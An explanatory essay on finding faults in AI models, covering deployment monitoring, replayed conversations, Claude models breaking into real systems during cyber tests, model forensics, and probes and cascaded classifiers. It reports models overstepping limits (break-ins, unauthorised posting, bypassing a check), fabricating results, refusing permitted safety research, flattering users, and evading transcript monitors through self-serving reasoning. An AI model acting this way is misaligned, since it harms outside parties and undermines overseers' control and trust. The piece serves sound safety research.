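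### Biology tests and the next model

The same month, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed the company's higher risk threshold for biology, which covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in his post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

The 20-step task shows how the judgement and the doubt can both be right. Suppose a developer sets the danger threshold at 50% success on a whole project. A model that gets 93% of steps right completes the project 23% of the time, which is below the threshold. Its successor gets 97% of steps right and completes the project 54% of the time, which is above it. The test classified both models correctly, but the first model's result gave no warning that the second would cross the threshold. Testing the steps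 separately might have given that warning if the testers knew what the steps were, but for a weapon that nobody has made before, they would have to guess.

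## Which problems in real models were found before release, and which only afterwards?

In an auditing game, the red team knows what is wrong with the model, but nobody knows in advance which faults ordinary training has produced by accident, so a search that finds nothing may have missed one. For many real faults, though, we can establish who noticed them, what those people were looking for, and whether the model was already in use.

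In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become extremely flattering. According to the opinion post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, the cause was training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had to withdraw an update that had made the flattery much worse.

Anthropic found a stranger fault in Claude Opus 4.5 before releasing it that November. When search results contained planted, defamatory stories about Anthropic, the model made up results of its own. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, which collects such cases, cites the explanation for this apparent deception in Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The model had taken the stories for an attempt to hijack it, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts.

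The UK's AI Security Institute also tested a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, along with two other Claude models, for *Investigating models for misalignment*. The institute found that Claude 4.5 models refused to help with certain kinds of safety research. Anthropic later looked into similar refusals and concluded that the model may have mistaken the requests for attempts to get round its safeguards.

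| Date | Fault | Who found it, and how | Before or after release | Did they know what to look for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o flatters users | Users, in ordinary chats | After | No |
| November 2025 | DeepSeek R1 writes less secure code when prompts mention certain political topics | CrowdStrike, with 30,250 prompts per model | After | Partly: it had a list of likely triggers |
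| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 makes up search results | Anthropic, in its pre-release audit | Before | Partly: the results contained planted stories |
| Late 2025 | Claude 4.5 models refuse some safety research | AI Security Institute, in outside tests | Before, for Opus 4.5 | Partly: it was testing for misbehaviour |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 passes off calculations as web searches | OpenAI, in ChatGPT conversations | After | No: OpenAI was not yet tracking this |
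| January 2026 | ChatGPT promises work it cannot do | OpenAI, from users' reactions | After | No |
| July 2026 | An OpenAI model gets round the limits of its test environment | OpenAI, in limited internal use | Before public release | No |
| July–August 2026 | Claude models break into real systems during tests | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | After, for the released models | Yes: it was looking for internet access |

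The two faults that testers found before the model was used both have fairly innocent explanations, and the ones that did real damage were found later. These eight well-documented cases show how much the discoveries depended on where somebody happened to look, but they can't show what share of faults companies catch in time.

### Following users' reactions

OpenAI has a way of searching ChatGPT conversations without a list of faults. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes three steps:

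1. A reasoning model reads past conversations, from users whose settings allow it, and picks out those in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. It works out whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, and quotes its evidence.
3. Models then group the diagnoses to show which faults recur.

One user had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where its centre was. Relying on out-of-date sources, ChatGPT described a different earthquake and kept insisting there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. Another user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background, which it could not do. A third asked for a spreadsheet macro in words that could mean deleting either certain cells or whole rows. Without asking which the user meant, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user lost data. Only the user's complaint revealed this last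 fault, because the code correctly did what it was written to do.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. This makes them a good place to look, but most violations may still be elsewhere. If a share d of conversations turn sour and violations are twice as common in those as in the rest, the share of all violations that they contain is

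2d / (1 + d)

If d is 5%, sour conversations contain about 10% of violations, so even a perfect search of them would miss the other 90%. The search would probably be especially bad at finding flattery like GPT-4o's, because flattered users often stay cheerful.

Sheahan checked the judging models' findings against known differences between OpenAI's models. The judges found that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o and said fewer untrue things, as users and OpenAI had already reported. This evidence is retrospective, though the judges weren't told which differences to expect. On a separate set of conversations labelled by humans, newer judges found more real faults and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI's o1, then about a year old, did worst of the three judges.

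The method is prospective because nobody has to describe the fault beforehand. But it finds the macro only after the rows are gone, so it can help only later users.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI also tries to find such faults before release. It builds its usual tests around prompts that earlier models handled badly, so they are poorly suited to estimating how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI cautions in the GPT-5.4 system card that the error rates on these tests don't represent average use.

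Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from ordinary conversations instead. They take conversations that users had with an older model Y, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model X write the next answer. One model then searches the answers for new kinds of fault, and others count the known kinds. For a fault c, the share of bad answers

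r_c(X → Y)

is the forecast of r_c(X), the rate at which X will show the fault once people are using it.

The main test covered 20 kinds of fault in GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, so the test was blind. But the forecasts used an improvement to the method that OpenAI made after releasing the model, so the test was not strictly prospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error across several releases at a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the forecasts with two alternatives, the usual tests on difficult prompts and the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model:

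| Kinds of fault | Replay beat the difficult prompts | Replay beat "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |
| Real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Real rate changed by less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |

Overall, replaying conversations predicted GPT-5.4's fault rates no better than assuming they would match its predecessor's. Replaying did better on the faults whose rates changed most, which matter most to a developer, but nobody can identify those faults until the real rates are known.

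The method also correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases with large changes, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. Most of these cases seem to come from retrospective analyses of earlier releases, since only four of the faults that both methods cover changed that much in GPT-5.4.

OpenAI knows of one new fault in these releases, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues report that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed this before release. However, they already knew about the fault when they ran the audit, and they call the result limited evidence because the behaviour was fairly common.

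Calculator hacking was also the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, a further test replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, which should produce matching rates if the replay is realistic. The rates often didn't match, which pointed to differences in the tools and software around the model, not to a change in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

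Models recognise conventional tests, and OpenAI notes that this has already affected alignment test results. Replayed conversations avoid this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it classified 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests.

Testing still can't reliably detect rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including it.

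The replays from ChatGPT also cover only the next answer, but some faults appear only over hours of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model trained for very long tasks. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it published results on a public website despite instructions to post them only in the company's internal chat.

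OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replay again tested the safeguards on known failures. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

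### Break-ins during security tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. It found three incidents the next day and reported them a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

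All four happened during exercises where Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the information in its intended target. It came across a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user data and deleted records. This happened in four separate runs.
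- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, a public collection of add-ons for the Python programming language. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut it down. It broke into another organisation's systems, then recognised a real company's name and stopped.
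- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but another configuration error prevented this, and it went on to break into an outsider's machine.

Nobody noticed any of this at the time, including the two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. The Opus 4.6 case was among them, and Anthropic found it only while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR.

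The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them, roughly 2%, and Claude read those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Anthropic regularly runs these exercises before releasing a model, so a fault found after release may have first appeared before it. The Opus 4.6 run took place in January, but Anthropic didn't read the transcript until about seven months later, when another company's disclosure suggested what to look for.

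The AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, and this time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### A second reading of the same transcripts

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, and Anthropic took this as what the model believed. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and attributed the behaviour to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

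Several experiments led to this change. The investigators showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and these copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly included this judgment at only 1% of its actions.

The investigators also restarted the model from just before it committed to the PyPI plan, and edited what it had just seen. When they gave it evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which it said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%. The model stopped using the original route only when it was told explicitly that it was connected to a live system on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

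The research model also did worse when investigators retested it. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that this model, its newest, stopped on its own, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When the investigators restarted the model from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome may have been mostly luck.

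They also examined Mythos 5's activations with a tool that turns them into a paragraph of text. At 234 actions, the model's reasoning referred to the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's text indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding reasoning did. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, found signs of words such as "probably" slightly more often when the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a comparison set).

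The internal evidence suggests that a model may have known it was not in a test, whereas researchers often worry that a model secretly knows it is in one. Anthropic considers this evidence weak because the first tool can produce made-up output. The investigators also knew which signal to search for because they knew that the internet was real. Anthropic doesn't report how often the tool gives the same reading when an environment is simulated, which makes the 19% hard to interpret.

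### Which checks would have raised an alarm?

Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack filters from its public products | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Claude Code's "auto mode", share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Caught it, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

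The filters have a perfect record, but they reacted to the instructions for the exercise, before the models had done anything, and would also stop a harmless exercise. Anthropic therefore leaves them off during security tests. Its new monitors for escapes from test environments reliably catch all these cases, but it built them for this kind of failure.

The transcript monitor missed the most serious incident because Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated that as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions. Removing the reasoning from all transcripts would not solve the problem, because the monitor needed it for the research model.

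Anthropic's pre-release audits had found some signs of this behaviour. Earlier system cards described milder versions, such as a model that searched for users' passwords during a task. But the company had never tested a model on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits.

Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure instead of breaking a rule, and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable. It now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning,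 compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Anthropic has since added a simulated version of the incidents to its pre-release tests. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are hard to extrapolate to real use, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour and a model may correctly identify the environment as a simulation.

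### Intent or confusion

A developer who catches a model doing something harmful still has to find out why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that deletes code meant to monitor it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to speed up a program, a filter that requires approval for any deletion may be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will look for a way round the filter. The post calls investigating such cases "model forensics". It defines a harmful act as misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm.

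The post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have less alarming explanations, including the made-up search results and the refused safety research. In another of the ten cases, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped when the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The cases were chosen to support the post's argument, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour has a less alarming explanation.

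In one investigation, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a small file. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the file. The model could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

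The researchers derived a prediction from each possible explanation and tested it. If the model was avoiding effort, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, then when asked about the same situation as an outsider, it should sometimes say the errors ought to be left alone, but it never said this.

They then tested whether the model knew that the developer would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting a model that knew to choose the narrow option more often after cheating, but it didn't. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They are cautious about the second conclusion because the model might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up.

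No one can check a model's motives against a known answer, so *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind this work, relies on agreement between independent experiments and not on the model's own account alone. Aditya and Gerson studied a related model, Kimi K2.5, which had to improve a funding email for a company whose technology was being used to monitor an ethnic minority. The model added a warning for the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content reduced this to 35%, a much larger effect than any other single change, though ethics was not the reason the model gave most often.

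Mythos 5 is harder to classify than either Kimi model. If it sincerely believed that the internet was simulated, the attack was a mistake by the post's definition, but if it knew the internet was real, the attack was misalignment. Anthropic's evidence suggests something in between, in which the model could recognise that the internet was real but kept reasoning itself into believing otherwise. This incident looked worse after further investigation, whereas the post's ten cases looked better.

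Forensics also requires that researchers can recreate the incident. They need the full transcript and a copy of the files, and live websites may have changed since the incident. In its multi-step reruns, Anthropic had another Claude model imitate the outside systems' responses, so the tested model may not have behaved exactly as it would have with the real systems.

### What the record leaves out

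Any list of known faults is incomplete and biased towards faults that annoy users, leave an obvious trace, or resemble something another company has just disclosed. Developers may also correct many faults during training without reporting them, in which case the public record understates how many they catch before release.

Outsiders can establish only part of this history. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, examined a harmful behaviour that arose naturally during one stage of training the open model OLMo 2. This was possible because the model's developers had published copies from before and after that stage. For most commercial models, outsiders have access only to the finished version, usually without its weights.

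For one narrow kind of fault, Anthropic's two scans allow a rough estimate of what is missing. Biologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two searches find a and b incidents, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

a × b / m

The first scan found three incidents and the second found four, including those three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, with none missing. But the formula assumes the scans are independent, and Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it ran the second scan. Both scans also looked for internet access, so they would probably have missed similar damage done by a model inside a system it was allowed to use.

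## What use is a detector that recognises only known problems?

Once Anthropic knew that its models had broken into real systems during tests, it could search 481 million old transcripts for signs of internet access. The search depended entirely on hindsight, but it answered the urgent question of whether the same thing had happened elsewhere.

A detector that recognises only known problems can also catch a known fault that returns. Developers retrain their models often, and a new change can bring back a fault that an earlier one removed. Programmers keep a test for every bug they fix and run all the tests on each new version for the same reason. Anthropic's simulated break-in serves this purpose for AI models.

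As the list of known faults grows, so does the number of detectors. *GateWatch* (2026) describes probes small enough for a developer to run many of them alongside a model, and stress-tests the system with 1,000 at once. That addresses the computing cost, but false alarms add up too. If each of 1,000 probes flags 0.01% of harmless conversations, independently of the others, the share that at least one of them flags is

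1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰

or about 9.5%. To keep the total to 1%, each probe would have to flag only about 0.001%.

A detector that is far too noisy for monitoring can still help check a suspicion. Suppose a model has deleted some safety code, and its developer thinks there is a 30% chance that this was sabotage. A probe flags 80% of known cases of sabotage and 10% of known honest mistakes. If it flags this case, the chance of sabotage rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 9%. The same probe would be useless for monitoring a million ordinary transcripts, because it might flag 100,000 harmless ones. The calculation assumes that the new case resembles the known ones.

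Developers can also use a detector for a known fault to check a repair, by running it again on the inputs that used to trigger it. But a lower score can mean either that the fault is gone or that the detector now misses it. *The Deception Problem* (2026), a newsletter from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that models trained against a lie detector may learn to evade it. Developers should also test the behaviour itself and keep at least one detector out of the training.

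### A probe for cyberattack requests

Google now runs probes of this kind on public versions of Gemini. Those probes draw on work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. The harm here comes from the user, but the probes learn from labelled examples, as deception probes do.

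The simplest probe averages over all the tokens, as the standard deception probe does, and this fails on long prompts. If an attacker puts a 300-token request in front of 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the request is only about 1/3,000 of the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still averages over the whole prompt.

The researchers' preferred design looks at ten tokens at a time. A small network turns the activations at token j into a value v_j, which measures how much the token looks like part of an attack, and a weight α_j. For the ten tokens ending at position t, the probe computes

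v̄_t = Σ α_j·v_j / Σ α_j

and the score for the prompt is the largest v̄_t anywhere in it. (The full probe combines ten sets of weights and values.) However much harmless code surrounds the request, it can't dilute the ten worst tokens.

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on about 3,200 prompts, none of them long, because adding long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. They set each threshold on separate data, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to judge the prompts. "Jailbreaks" in the table are tricks for getting round a model's safety training.

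| | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Ten-token probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed, short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed, long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
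| Missed, attacks that build up over several messages | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed, known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed, attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The ten-token probe almost solves the problem of long prompts without having trained on any. But its designers knew that long prompts defeated the older probes, so they were repairing a known weakness. The repair also took some care, because another design, which relied on the highest-scoring single tokens, caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

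The last row is the most worrying for a developer facing determined attackers. A language model rewrote each attack as a story, and a second check confirmed that Gemini's answer was still harmful. The ten-token probe missed more than 40% of these attacks. The researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### A cheap probe followed by a costly reviewer

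A company that refused every prompt the ten-token probe flagged would turn away about 7 in 1,000 ordinary requests. It can avoid this by sending the flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate reviewer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost as

total = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless cases that the first stage passes on. (They ignore harmful ones because these are so rare.)

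Suppose again that 100 of a million transcripts are bad, and that a probe catches 95% of the bad ones and flags 1% of the others. A language model then reads the transcripts the probe flagged. Of those, it catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Finally, a person reads the transcripts the language model flagged. In this example, the probe costs $10 for the whole million, the language model costs one cent per transcript, and the person costs $5 per transcript.

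| Stage | Transcripts it receives | Bad ones it flags | Harmless ones it flags | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,000,000 | 95 | 9,999 | $10 |
| Language model | 10,094 | 76 | 100 | $101 |
| Person | 176 | 76, with no mistakes | 0 | $880 |

The total is $991. Without the probe, the language model would cost $10,000 and flag 80 bad transcripts along with 9,999 harmless ones, and paying a person to read them all would cost another $50,395. The probe therefore misses four bad transcripts that the language model would have flagged, but saves about $59,000, mostly in human time.

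These savings depend on the two stages making different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that their false positive rates multiply, here to 1% × 1% = 0.01%, only if their errors are independent. If the language model tends to make the same mistakes as the probe and flags 30% of the harmless transcripts it receives, the person gets about 3,000 false alarms instead of 100, and the person's review costs over $15,000. The paper adds that two prompts to the same model don't count as two stages, because "they are one detector with extra latency".

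A probe and a separate language model seem to differ enough to be worth combining. Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, less than a tenth of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide enough that Flash alone could be more accurate.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a similar system at Anthropic that looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. The probe can flag so many because its flags only lead to a second check. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to computing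 costs, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. An earlier system had 13 in 695,000 attempts. The new system is probably harder to break, but if weaknesses turned up at the same rate as in the earlier one, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

The language model that reviews flagged transcripts never receives the ones the probe misses. Suppose attackers find a kind of request that the probe catches only 12% of the time, as happened with the attention probe on long prompts. Of 100 bad transcripts, the language model would receive 12. The developer could double the cost of review by adding 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, but on average these would include only about one of the other 88.

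### What silence is worth

The calculation for a silent deception probe applies to any other detector too. With π for the chance of a fault before the test and d for the share of such faults that the detector catches, the chance of a fault after a silent test is

π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

if the detector never raises false alarms. Silence lowers a 10% chance to 1.1% if the detector catches 90% of such faults, but only to 8.2% if it catches 20%.

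The attention probe shows how much d can vary for one detector. If one prompt in ten is an attack, a prompt that the probe passes has about a 1.1% chance of being an attack if it is short and an 8.9% chance if it is long. Kramár and colleagues could measure this because they had labelled long attacks, but no such examples exist for a hidden fault that nobody has described.

Adding detectors helps only if they have different blind spots. Five independent detectors that each catch 20% of faults would, if all were silent, lower the chance from 10% to 3.5%. But suppose half of all possible faults leave no sign that any of them can read. Then even a thousand silent detectors can't bring the chance below

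0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9)

which is 5.3%.

A developer who wants to say that a model has no hidden fault needs much more than this. To lower the probability of a hidden fault from 10% to 0.1%, the detector has to catch 99.1% of the faults the model might have. To be 95% confident of that rate, researchers would have to test the detector on about 330 confirmed faults, representative of the unknown ones, without missing any. A developer can support a narrower statement, such as that it tested the model for 40 known faults, found none, and has measured how often each test works.

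### How much should internal evidence count?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and is a co-author of the Gemini paper, used to think interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, meaning ones with something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. In 2025, Nanda argued that, without a breakthrough, neither interpretability nor black-box testing is likely to provide such safeguards for AI far more capable than people. Interpretability tools miss things, researchers have no known correct answers to check their accounts of a model's computation against, and failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none.

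Nanda still wants developers to use these tools. A probe that takes little compute makes a good first stage, and even a tool that misses many problems is useful if its errors differ from those of the other checks. The tools can also suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers can test in other ways. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a later statement from Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, reports that most existing techniques struggle with large models that work as agents and reason at length.

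FAR.AI's deception team is more hopeful about white-box methods. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that a model that deceives strategically has to keep track of both the truth and its own story, so there should be something inside it for a probe to find. A language model that reads transcripts has no such access, and it has weaknesses of its own. FAR.AI built three test models to demonstrate them:

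- One judges other models' transcripts accurately, but declares its own safe when they contain help with biological weapons.
- One writes code that only passes the given test, with an argument that persuades a weaker model to accept it.
- One has a secret goal of using the word "incidentally" in answers about physics, and denies it convincingly unless the prompt contains a password.

A linear probe can't collude with a model or be persuaded by its arguments. These models show that a monitor that reads transcripts can fail, but not how often it fails or whether a probe would have done better. FAR.AI also points to the blue team's failure in the sandbagging game, but the probes raised false alarms there too. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* reports that in the AI Security Institute's work on sandbagging, probes at first did better than a black-box monitor, then got worse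 with larger models and harder tasks.

FAR.AI acknowledges that probes may transfer less well to new situations than language models, which already encode a great deal about the world. It is more confident that models won't learn to evade probes during ordinary training, because changing a model's internal representations tends to damage its abilities and ordinary training puts little pressure on those representations to change. The warning in its newsletter is compatible with this because it concerns training that uses the detector directly.

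Larger experiments could settle much of the disagreement between Nanda and FAR.AI, which concerns how well probes transfer and how easily models evade them. The rest comes from their different standards. Nanda asks whether any method can give near-certainty, while FAR.AI asks which methods deserve more research. Probes could be the best detectors available and still fall far short of 99.9%. Both want developers to combine the two kinds of monitoring.

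Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. Suppose a tool that examines a model's internals indicates that an action will have terrible consequences, but no human can see how, even after an explanation. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* predicts that this wouldn't persuade a company to do anything as costly as withdrawing the model, even if the tool had strong theoretical and experimental support. People would need to see the model do something they can recognise as bad.

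On this view, internal methods are most useful for finding an input that makes the model visibly misbehave. The search must not be too aggressive, because with enough effort a researcher might make any model look bad. Internal methods can also support one explanation of an incident over another, and give developers something to test fixes against. Redwood Research allows that internal evidence might be enough if it also predicted what the model did next.

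One commenter on the post expects people to ignore internal warnings at first, but then a model will do something plainly wrong and investigators will look for the causes. If the internal tools can predict such behaviour, the commenter argues, people will start to take them seriously, so it makes sense to develop them now. The post's author agreed that a first confirmed case would make later internal evidence more convincing, but thought the effect might be small unless this happened many times with models in real use.

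That exchange is mostly about the standard of proof. A probe with a better AUROC wouldn't resolve it, because the people who decide may not trust a number they can't check. It also involves a factual question about how executives and officials would react to such an alarm, and so far both sides are guessing.

The standard also depends on what the alarm is for. If a probe catches 55% of bad cases and flags 5% of harmless ones, an alarm raises a 1% probability that a case is bad to 10%. That easily justifies paying someone $5 to read a transcript, but it is weak grounds for cancelling a release. Redwood Research suggests that companies could commit in advance, possibly in a binding contract, to how they will respond if a detector finds misalignment. They would then have to agree on how much proof is enough before they knew whose model was under suspicion.
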